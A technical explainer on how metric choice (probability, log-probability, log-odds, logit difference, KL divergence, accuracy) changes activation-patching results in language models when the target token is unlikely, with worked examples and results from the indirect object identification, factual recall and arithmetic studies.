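# Choosing a metric for activation patching when the target token is unlikely

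## Activation patching and what makes a target token unlikely

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model are responsible for a given output. A researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. A large change means that the answer depends on information in the copied value. The method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the algorithms inside trained neural networks.

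A language model's output is a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. There are several ways to reduce these probabilities to a single number that measures how patching changes the output. The choice among them needs particular care when the word under study, the target token, has a low probability in one or both runs, because the usual metrics can then rank the same parts of the model differently.

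### From tokens to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models in the patching literature are transformers, and much of that literature relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then computes an output from the current vector and adds that output to it. This running total is the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

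Attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) add their outputs to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position it distributes weights over the tokens up to that point, and it "attends" to those with large weights. The heads in a layer work in parallel, each adding its own output. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is the standard test model in this field, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Apart from constants, its final residual stream at any position is the sum of 157 terms: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

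To turn that sum into a prediction, the model recentres it and rescales it to a standard size (the final layer normalisation), then multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, called its logit. Each component would add a fixed amount to each logit if not for the normalisation, which makes that amount depend a little on the size of the whole sum. Contributions to the logits therefore add up only approximately.

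A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a token t with logit z(t),

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Rome" and 0 for "the". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. Now raise the logit of "the" to 5 and leave the others alone. "Paris" drops to 0.47 although its own logit has not moved. The ratio of "Paris" to "Rome" stays where it was, at exp(5 − 3), or about 7.4. Adding the same amount to all three logits would change nothing at all.

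### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the procedure as three runs of the same model:

1. The clean run. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which the answer is "Paris", and store the activations, meaning the outputs of the internal components.
2. The corrupted run. Give it "The Colosseum is in" and record the output, which should favour "Rome".
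3. The patched run. Give it the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen component substitute the activation from the clean run. Every later step then works from the substituted value.

The patching effect is the metric's value in the patched run minus its value in the corrupted run. Researchers often divide it by the gap between the clean and corrupted values, which gives a recovery score of 1 for full restoration and 0 for no effect. They repeat the patched run for every component of interest, one forward pass each, and plot the results. The procedure has hardly changed since, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for people outside the field, uses the same clean and corrupted reference values and the same three passes.

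Activation patching can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of pairing a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the components that process which politician is named, but misses those that register "the answer is a country", because they do the same thing in both runs. What the experiment can find therefore depends on how the prompt is corrupted, whether by swapping key words or by adding random noise to their embeddings.

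The procedure above, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run, is called denoising. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to see which of them break the answer. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can identify different components. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component C produces the answer only when components A and B are both intact. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted. Noising finds all three, because breaking any of them breaks the answer. If C instead needs only one of A and B, denoising finds all three, because restoring any of them restores the answer, and noising finds only C, because breaking A or B alone leaves the other intact.

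Denoising results are also harder to interpret for late components, because a late component's clean activation already reflects the clean outputs of the earlier components that feed it. Patching it alone can restore an answer that took many earlier components to produce, without revealing their individual contributions.

### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence about metrics comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference between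 the two names was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. But the right name's mean probability was only 49%, and most of the remaining probability presumably goes to words that are neither name.

A circuit is the set of components that together do the task. The one Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads in seven classes. They label each head by layer and number, counting from zero. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name movers. At the end of the sentence, they attend to the earlier names, mostly to the right one, and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), where S stands for the subject of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and pass on a signal that turns the name movers' attention away from "John". The signal is partly about the name but more about its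 position.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, attend to the names as name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. The evidence came from a form of noising in which the team took activations from sentences with three unrelated names and patched them in only along the direct route from each head to the logits. This reduced the logit difference between Mary and John when applied to a name mover and increased it when applied to a negative name mover.

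Some parts of a trained model push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge against high-loss mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific role. When earlier components already predict a token that has appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's logit, which curbs naive repetition. This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect by the paper's measure, and it improves the model's predictions overall. A negative component like this is a regular working part of the model, so a patching metric that cannot detect it gives an incomplete account.

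Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses denoising to study the same circuit. It corrupts the sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which flips the right answer, and then restores the whole residual stream at one position and one layer at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the changed name brings the original answer back. Around layers 7 and 8, the effective position shifts to the end of the sentence, which is where the S-inhibition heads are. Nanda notes that the experiment traces where the information about the second name travels, but doesn't show what the model computes with it.

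The task also provides a real example of components that can replace each other. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once by fixing their outputs at average values, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of this work compensated.

### Three ways for the target to be unlikely

In the standard design, the target is likely in the clean run and unlikely in the corrupted run. Most published patching studies use this design because researchers tend to start with something the model does well and then break it. For IOI sentences, Zhang and Nanda found that changing the second "John" to "Mary" lowers the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, and replacing all three names with unrelated ones lowers it to 0.0005. Some researchers select prompts for this pattern. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models attach citations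 to text, patches only pairs of prompts where the top token is clearly an opening bracket that begins a citation in one run and clearly a full stop in the other.

Zhang and Nanda's set of factual prompts has 145 pairs, and GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, answers them with 49% accuracy. So on about half of those prompts, the right answer is not the model's top choice even before any corruption.

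A target can also be unlikely in both runs, as when a researcher wants to explain a rare continuation. For example, the probability of "No" might rise from 0.001 to 0.008 between two prompts while "Yes" stays close to 0.98 in each. "Yes" is then the dominant token, the one that holds most of the probability. In other cases, no token is dominant. Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, intervened on models to see how they match verbs to subjects, with continuations such as "confuses" and "confuse" after "The athlete". So many verbs could follow those two words that neither form is likely to get much probability, even if the model strongly prefers the grammatical one. Researchers who study grammar handle this by comparing two continuations. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, scores an intervention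 by how far it shifts the odds between them. That works when the experiment has a natural pair. For a rare continuation with no obvious counterpart, the researcher has to choose the comparison token, and the choice affects the result.

The remaining case is a token that would be likely if an instruction did not suppress it. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Meta's Llama-2-chat models to answer truthfully in one word but never to use a forbidden word. For example, they asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. Forbidding "California" conflicts with the correct answer, while forbidding "Florida" does not. Across their dataset, forbidding the correct answer cut its odds, the ratio p/(1−p), by a factor of more than 1,000 on average compared with forbidding a wrong one. A 1,000-fold cut would lower a token's probability from 96% to a little over 2%.

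As in the standard design, the target is likely in one run and unlikely in the other, but here the behaviour to be explained occurs in the run where the target is unlikely. An IOI study is meant to explain what produces "Mary", and the corrupted run serves as a baseline. The forbidden-fact study is meant to explain what suppresses "California", so its main finding is which components lower the target's probability. The researchers copied component outputs from the prompts with the conflict into the matching prompts without it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 35 of the 1,057 components were enough to reproduce the full average suppression. A metric that loses resolution near zero would be a poor fit for this experiment, because the target's probability ends up near zero in the patched runs.

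### One prompt or many

All three cases concern the probability of one token after one given prompt, which a single forward pass gives directly, however small it is. Research on rare-event estimation deals with different quantities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) draws prompts at random and estimates how often a chosen token gets the highest logit, for tokens where this happens between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) keeps that setting and offers a new estimator. Other papers from 2026 look for rare events among whole completions, where there are far too many possible continuations to list. These include *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling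 for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues).

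## How one change in the logits reads on each metric

Patching a component's activation affects the output only by raising some logits and lowering others, and the metric reduces those changes to one number. When the target token is unlikely, common metrics give very different numbers for the same changes.

### Formulas and slopes

Let t be the target token, with logit z(t) and probability p. Let Z be the sum of exp(z(j)) over every token j in the vocabulary, so that p = exp(z(t))/Z. All logarithms in what follows are natural. Four of the metrics are simple functions of the logits:

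- Probability is p itself.
- Log-probability is log p, which equals z(t) − log Z.
- Log-odds is log(p/(1 − p)).
- Logit difference is z(t) − z(k), where k is the comparison token.

The log-probabilities of t and k both contain the term −log Z, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference between their logits therefore equals the difference between their log-probabilities, which is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. Changing only another token's logit does not affect this difference.

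The slope of a metric with respect to a logit is how much the metric changes per unit change in that logit, for a small change. As z(j) increases, log Z increases at the rate exp(z(j))/Z, which is p(j). Since log p = z(t) − log Z, the slope of log p is 1 − p with respect to the target's logit and −p(j) with respect to any other logit z(j). A small change in p equals p times the change in log p, so each slope of p is p times the corresponding slope of log p.

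| Metric | Slope for the target's logit | Slope for another token's logit z(j) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | p(1 − p) | −p × p(j) |
| Log-probability | 1 − p | −p(j) |
| Log-odds | 1 | −p(j)/(1 − p) |
| Logit difference | 1 | −1 for the comparison token, 0 for the rest |

If one logit changes by c while the others stay fixed, that token's log-odds changes by exactly c, for a change of any size. Wang and colleagues prove this in the forbidden-fact study, which uses log-odds as its main metric. Let S be the sum of exp(z(j)) over every token except the target. The target's probability is then p = exp(z(t))/(exp(z(t)) + S), so p/(1 − p) = exp(z(t))/S and the log-odds is z(t) − log S. Because S does not contain z(t), adding c to z(t) adds c to the log-odds.

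As the proof shows, log-odds is the target's logit minus log S, a smooth maximum of the rival logits. If one rival holds nearly all the remaining probability, log S is close to that rival's logit, so log-odds is close to the logit difference between the target and that rival.

For a target with p = 0.0001, the slope of probability with respect to the target's logit is about 0.0001, so a small change in the logit hardly changes the probability. The slope of log-probability is 0.9999, so log-probability rises almost one for one with the logit. But log-probability also depends on the other tokens' logits. If the dominant token has a probability of 0.9, lowering its logit slightly raises the target's log-probability about nine tenths as much as raising the target's own logit by the same amount. Heimersheim and Nanda list this as a flaw of log-probability, under the name "inhibition". The model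 can promote an answer either by raising its logit or by lowering the other top logits, and log-probability cannot distinguish between these two, which are probably different mechanisms.

Log-probability also has a flat region, at the top of the range, where 1 − p is close to zero. Wang and colleagues give the example of a token that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. This requires its logit to rise by 9.22, which raises its log-odds by the same amount but its probability by less than one percentage point and its log-probability by only 0.01. At the bottom of the range, log-odds and log-probability are nearly equal, because they differ by −log(1 − p), which is about 0.0001 when p is 0.0001.

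### Four patches on an invented example

In an invented vocabulary of 1,001 tokens, one dominant token has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 1,000 has 0.0001. The target and the comparison token are both among those 1,000. The dominant token's logit is 9.1 higher than every other token's, since log(0.9/0.0001) = 9.1.

Suppose four patches each change the logits differently. The first adds 2 to the target's logit. The second subtracts 2 from the dominant token's logit. The third multiplies every logit by 0.8, which can happen when a patch alters the rescaling in the final layer normalisation. The fourth adds 2 to the logits of both the target and the comparison token.

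| Change in the metric | Target +2 | Dominant −2 | All logits × 0.8 | Target and comparison +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.00064 | 0.00035 | 0.00031 | 0.00064 |
| Log-probability | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Log-odds | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Target minus dominant | 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 2 |
| Target minus comparison | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the unpatched run | 0.0004 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.0009 |
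| Accuracy (is the target the top token?) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The target's log-probability rises because the dominant token's logit falls. Subtracting 2 from that logit multiplies the token's term in the softmax sum by exp(−2), or 0.1353. If the original sum is scaled to 1, the term shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1218. The other 1,000 tokens still contribute 0.1, so the new total is 0.2218. Dividing by that total multiplies every rare token's probability by 4.51, which raises the log-probability of the target and each of the other 999 rare tokens by 1.51.

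On log-probability, a patch that leaves the target's logit unchanged scores three quarters as much as one that raises it by 2. The logit difference between the target and the dominant token gives both patches the same score. Whether the first patch should count depends on the question. To explain why a model leans towards "No" over "Yes", a researcher would want to count a component that lowers "Yes". To explain why it leans towards "No" in particular, rather than any other unlikely word, the researcher needs a metric that leaves out general effects but still registers a rise in the target's own logit. Only the logit difference between the target and another unlikely token does both. However, it gives zero to the patch that raises both of those tokens' logits by the same amount, which may be wrong if that joint rise is part of what needs explaining.

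Scaling the logits leaves the logit difference unchanged in this example only because the target and the comparison token start with equal logits. If the target's logit had started 1 higher, multiplying both by 0.8 would have reduced the difference by 0.2.

Another option is the target's raw logit, with nothing subtracted, but the scaling patch can change it by different amounts even when the starting probabilities are the same. If the rare tokens all have a logit of 0, multiplying by 0.8 leaves the target's logit at 0. If they all have a logit of −5 and the dominant token is still 9.1 higher, the probabilities are identical, but the same patch raises the target's logit by 1. Heimersheim and Nanda call the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" because adding a constant to every logit changes the metric's starting value without changing the output. They find that it tends to work in practice,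 and that shifting the logits to have a mean of zero can help.

Probability rises by less than 0.001 under all four patches. The size of the rise depends almost entirely on the starting probability. If the target had started at 0.3, adding 2 to its logit would have raised it to 0.76, a gain of 46 percentage points, about 700 times the gain from 0.0001. This is close to the largest gain that 2 logits can produce, which occurs when a token goes from 0.27 to 0.73. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with an example in which a 2-logit increase adds either 1 or 40 percentage points.

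They regard logits as the more natural unit because a transformer works by addition. If a head always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, it adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the other name, whatever the rest of the model contributes. Its effect on probability, however, depends on the logits the other components produce. They note that this additivity does not hold everywhere, since a component's output can depend on the outputs of earlier components.

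Probability, log-probability and log-odds all give the same order of components on a single prompt, from the largest rise to the largest fall, because all three increase whenever the target's probability does. The spacing between components differs, which matters when a researcher compares the size of a rise with the size of a fall, sets a cut-off for large effects, or averages over prompts. Logit difference and KL divergence can give a different order even on one prompt, because they depend on more than the target's probability.

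### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a reference distribution P and a second distribution Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(j) log(P(j)/Q(j)),

with the sum again over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Its appeal for patching is that it needs no target or comparison token, and that it counts any departure from the reference, up or down. Heimersheim and Nanda mention it as a proposed remedy for negative components, which can otherwise offset positive ones in a circuit's total score, though it also picks up a lot of variation that a researcher may not care about.

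The KL divergence from the unpatched run weights each token's term by that token's reference probability. In the invented example, the target's weight is 0.0001, and the divergence is about 670 times larger for the patch on the dominant token than for the patch on the target. When only the target's logit changes, by an amount c, the divergence is log(1 + p(exp(c) − 1)) − pc, where p is the target's reference probability. For small c this is approximately p(1 − p)c²/2, so for an unlikely target the divergence shrinks in proportion to p, however important the component is to the target.

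The choice of reference run makes a difference here. Zhang and Nanda use denoising and always measure from the clean run. They define the effect as the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run minus the patched run's divergence from it. Writing out the two sums and cancelling what they share leaves

Σ P_clean(j) × [log P_patched(j) − log P_corrupted(j)].

The effect is thus an average change in log-probability over all tokens, weighted by their clean-run probabilities. In the standard design, the target has a large weight, so KL divergence works reasonably well. In the earlier example of "No" and "Yes", "No" has a weight of only 0.008. Even if a patch restores its probability from 0.001 to 0.008, raising its log-probability by 2.08, "No" contributes less than 0.02 to the effect.

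### Accuracy and rank

Accuracy records whether the target is the model's top choice, and rank records its position in the list. In the invented example, the target needs 9.1 more logits to match the dominant token, so accuracy stays at zero for any smaller improvement. Suppose five components each add 2 logits to the target. Restoring up to four of them leaves accuracy at zero, but restoring all five adds 10 logits and makes the target the top choice. A researcher could therefore conclude that none of the five matters after patching them separately, or that only the last one matters after patching them cumulatively.

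Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem by patching layers of GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of the last competing tokens, and is flat elsewhere. Its probability jumps around layer 17, although the logit difference rises only modestly there. Log-probability levels off after layer 17, while the logit difference keeps growing.

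They recommend continuous metrics for exploring which components are involved, and accept accuracy for confirming that a proposed circuit gets the answer right. Accuracy is of little use for this when the target is unlikely, because if the target is not the top choice in the clean run, a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly still scores zero. Rank can still change, but the size of the change depends on how many other tokens have similar logits. In the invented example, adding 2 to the target's logit lifts it from a tie among 1,000 tokens to second place, and adding another 7 would leave it there.

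### Averaging over prompts

Probability and log-probability can rank components differently once patching effects are averaged over many prompts, as they are in most studies. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.3 on one prompt and 0.0001 on another. Component A adds 1 to the target's logit on the first prompt and does nothing on the second. Component B does nothing on the first and adds 2 on the second. The mean change in probability is 0.12 for A and 0.0003 for B, so A appears to matter almost 400 times as much. The mean change in log-probability is 0.29 for A and 1.00 for B, which reverses the order. The mean change in log-odds also ranks B higher, with 0.5 for A and 1 for B.

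Prompts where the target already has a moderate probability dominate the average change in probability. If a set mixes likely and unlikely targets, the average may reflect only the likely ones.

Log-probability has the opposite bias, because it has no lower limit. If a patch lowers the target from 0.01 to one in a billion on a single prompt, the log-probability falls by 16. In an average over 100 prompts, that one prompt has the same effect as a 15% cut in the target's probability on every prompt. The mean probability would fall by only 0.0001. Both averages are valid, but an experimenter who reports only one is choosing which prompts count.

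*Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits from gradients, reports a probability difference alongside the logit difference. This is the probability of the clean prompt's answer minus that of the corrupted prompt's answer, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The paper argues that the probability difference is easier to compare across prompts when the two answers' combined share of the total probability varies widely. This argument has some merit, because a logit difference of 3 is the same whether the two tokens share 95% of the probability or 0.1%, but the preference only has much effect on what the model writes in the first case. A bounded metric also prevents one extreme prompt from dominating the average.

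For unlikely targets, though, the same property is a drawback. If both answers have probabilities below 0.001, they differ by less than 0.001, so the prompt adds almost nothing to the average, however much the patch changes their ratio. *Beyond Patching* uses another form of the metric for tasks with many acceptable answers. One such task asks for a year later than a given year, and the metric sums the probabilities of all the acceptable years and subtracts those of all the unacceptable ones. This pooling can help when a target is unlikely only because many equivalent tokens share the probability, but not when the target is a single rare token with no equivalents.

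Averaging over prompts can also hide a component's effect on any of these metrics. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found a few components with a real effect on only one prompt in a set, such as those that respond to a particular name in the indirect object task, so their average effect is small. The average is also small when a component raises the metric on some prompts and lowers it on others. To reduce this cancellation in their estimates, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute sizes of the effects, which discards their direction.

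### Gradient approximations

One forward pass per component becomes impractical for small components in large models. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching, Nanda's faster alternative, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each component, it multiplies the difference between the two runs' activations by the gradient of the metric:

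estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · gradient of the metric at the old activation.

Attribution patching uses a linear approximation of the metric around the starting run, so its scores depend on the metric's slope there. The gradient of the target token's probability, p, is p times the gradient of its log-probability. On one prompt, using probability instead of log-probability therefore multiplies every component's score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. When scores are averaged over several prompts, each prompt's scores are multiplied by its own p, so prompts where the target is unlikely contribute almost nothing.

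The linear estimate can also be far off for large effects. Suppose a patch in the invented example adds 9.1 to the target's logit, which raises the target's probability to 0.47, level with the dominant token. The initial slope of probability with respect to the logit is 0.0001, so the linear estimate of the rise is 0.0009, about 500 times too small. For log-probability, the linear estimate is 9.1 and the true rise is 8.5.

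When the target is nearly certain, log-probability barely responds to small changes in the target's logit. At p = 0.99, its slope is 0.01. If a patch lowers the target's logit by 9.2, bringing p down to about 0.01, log-probability falls by 4.6, but the linear estimate is a fall of 0.09. When the target is likely in one run and unlikely in the other, the gradient of log-probability is more informative in the run where the target is unlikely. Log-odds has a slope of 1 with respect to the target's logit in both runs.

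If the metric is KL divergence from the starting run, every effect estimated from gradients is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that this divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative. That makes the starting point a minimum, where every gradient is zero. The paper uses task-specific metrics such as logit difference instead.

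A metric that is linear in the logits removes the curvature of the final softmax, but not the curvature inside the network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses five metrics to compare attribution patching with exact patching of the input to each of 128 neurons in layer 23, the last layer of Pythia-410M. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true effect, before and after a correction for curvature.

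| Metric | Error of attribution patching | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 33.3% | 9.4% |
| Logit difference | 38.9% | 11.8% |
| Log-probability | 40.9% | 15.4% |
| Probability | 40.9% | 15.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 40.9% | 15.4% |

Cross-entropy is log-probability with the sign reversed, so those two rows must match. Zhang and Wang attribute the match between probability and log-probability to the small size of the patches, which move the output so little that each metric is nearly a linear function of the other. Expressing the error as a percentage then cancels the difference in slope. The comparison therefore does not cover the cases where probability does worst, namely large changes to an unlikely token and averages over prompts with very different baselines. It suggests that the metric is a secondary source of error for small patches. Switching from log-probability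 to the raw logit removes less than a fifth of the error before correction, and the 95% confidence intervals for the uncorrected errors overlap.

In an experiment on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components were responsible for 80% of attribution patching's error. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching only as a filter, then patch the highest-scoring components exactly. This catches components whose scores are too high but misses those whose scores are wrongly close to zero. A metric with almost no slope at the starting point produces the second kind of error.

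## Probability near zero: hidden negative components and inflated ratios

Exact patching avoids the errors of a linear estimate, but it can still miss components if the metric is probability. Probability cannot fall below zero, so if the target starts at 0.03, a patch can lower it by at most 0.03 but raise it by up to 0.97. Negative components can therefore show very little effect, as Zhang and Nanda demonstrated on the indirect object task.

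### The floor in the indirect object task

Each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads was patched in turn, and the effects were averaged over 500 sentences. In the corrupted sentences, the second "John" was changed to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The target was still "Mary", the right answer for the original sentence. A head counted as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

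The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, should stand out in this experiment. They lower the logit of "Mary" in the original sentence and presumably lower the logit of "John" in the corrupted one. Copying either head's clean activation into the corrupted run therefore lowers the logit of "Mary" and raises that of "John", and both changes make "Mary" less likely.

Logit difference and KL divergence detected both negative heads, but probability missed head 11.10. "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015. The threshold for negative heads was two standard deviations below the mean, or −0.027, and head 11.10 missed it with an effect of −0.022.

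Despite that small score, the head removed nearly three quarters of the original probability. If we treat the averages as if they came from one prompt, the fall from 0.03 to 0.008 is a drop of 1.3 in log-odds. To reach the threshold, the head would have had to lower the probability to 0.003, a drop of 2.3. A positive head could reach the required score of 0.033 by raising the probability to 0.063, a gain of less than 0.8. A negative head therefore needed an effect about three times as large in log-odds to count as detected.

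One near miss is limited evidence, since a slightly looser threshold would have caught 11.10, which was 1.7 standard deviations below the mean. All three metrics also found the same five positive heads (5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9). The test with three unrelated names is more convincing, because the average probability of "Mary" is only 0.0005 there and no patch can lower it by more than that. In that test, logit difference still detected both negative heads, but probability detected neither.

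Adding Gaussian noise to the second "John" instead of replacing it with a different name left "Mary" with a higher baseline probability, 0.13 on average, and the probability metric then detected both negative heads. But it also marked head 0.10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the head's normal behaviour.

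How close the target's probability is to the floor depends on which run receives the patch. All of these experiments used denoising. With noising, the patch goes into the clean run, where "Mary" has a probability of 0.48, so disabling a negative head could raise it by as much as 0.52. Switching to noising only helps if the target is likely in the clean run. A target with a probability of 0.001 in one run and 0.008 in the other is close to the floor in both.

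Sorting the scores from a single prompt would still put the negative heads at the bottom of the list. But the floor at zero probability hides how large their effects are compared with those of positive heads, so a negative head with a strong effect can fail a shared threshold or look blank on a heat map.

### Corrupting the other two names

Zhang and Nanda also left the second "John" unchanged and corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, either by substituting unrelated names or by adding noise. This design isolates the heads that copy names to the output and the heads that counteract them.

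| Corruption | Metric | Name movers detected | Negative name movers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 9.9 | None |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
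| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

Only logit difference revealed the negative heads. The fact that probability cannot fall below zero can explain why it did not reveal them under token replacement, since "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted sentence and should already be very unlikely there. But KL divergence did not reveal them either, and this limit cannot be the reason, because KL divergence averages changes in log-probability, which has no lower limit.

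*Beyond Patching* warns that important negative components can also be left out when researchers use KL divergence to find circuits from gradients. This can happen because KL divergence penalises every shift in probability equally, so it cannot distinguish a component that pushes probability towards the right answer from one that pushes it away from wrong answers. The same problem may partly explain the omission here, but KL divergence did find both heads when only the second name changed.

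In another of Zhang and Nanda's tasks, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Under token replacement, only KL divergence flagged a negative head, 10.7, while logit difference and probability flagged none. Logit difference has the best record on the indirect object task, but across the two tasks, no metric flagged every negative head that the others did.

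### Factual recall

Measuring probability can also change where in the sentence an effect seems to be. Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that language models recall facts mainly in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". Their experiments used Gaussian noise and measured probability.

Zhang and Nanda tested this proposal on GPT-2 XL with their 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored the clean MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at one token position, then repeated this for other layers and positions. To compare positions, they added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

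| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under token replacement, the last subject token appears more than four times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability, but almost equally important when measured by logit difference. Under noise, the two metrics rank them differently. Zhang and Nanda saw the same tendency in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

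A gap of this kind could arise because probability is a nonlinear function of the logits. Suppose the right answer starts at a probability of 0.0025, and one patch adds 3 to its logit while another adds 5. The second effect is 1.7 times as large as the first in logits, but about six times as large in probability, where the rises are 0.045 and 0.27. The comparison token could also cause the gap, because a patch that lowers the wrong answer's logit raises the logit difference without raising the right answer's probability much.

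These ratios show that the metrics disagree, but not which one is right, because nobody has an independent account of how GPT-2 XL recalls these facts. The indirect object task has a known circuit to compare with, but that comparison is not neutral because Wang and colleagues used logit difference to identify the negative heads, though McDougall and colleagues' later work on web text supports their finding for head 10.7.

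### Dividing by a tiny probability

An obvious remedy for small effects near zero is to express them relative to the starting probability. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, did this in a study of questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" They ran a model on two questions with different numbers and copied activations from the first run into the second. Let r be the answer to the first question, which is the target, and r′ the answer to the second. With P for probabilities before the patch and P* for those after it, their measure is

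effect = ½ × [(P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′)].

The first term is the relative rise in the target's probability. The second is how far the other answer's probability has fallen, relative to its value after the patch. The formula simplifies to

effect = ½ × [P*(r)/P(r) + P(r′)/P*(r′)] − 1,

which is the average of two ratios, minus 1.

When Zhang and Nanda applied this measure to arithmetic in GPT-J, they found an extremely sharp peak at certain MLP layers under token replacement. They traced the peak to the first term, which was usually much larger than the second. Token replacement changes the question in the prompt, so the target's probability in the corrupted run is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the differences between layers. Gaussian noise magnified them much less because it usually left the target with a non-negligible probability.

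On a single prompt, P(r) is the same for every layer, so dividing by it enlarges the first term but leaves the layers in the same order and relative spacing as plain probability. Over many prompts, the division also changes how much each prompt counts. A rise from 0.01 to 0.5 adds 24.5 to the score through the first term, while a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 49.5, although the target is still very unlikely afterwards. If one prompt in a set of 50 takes the target from one in a million to one in a thousand, it adds 10 to the average by itself.

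The relative measure also fails to solve the problem with negative components, because its scores cannot fall below −1 but have no fixed upper limit. If the other answer's probability stays the same, a patch that multiplies the target's probability by ten scores 4.5, while a patch that divides it by ten scores only −0.45.

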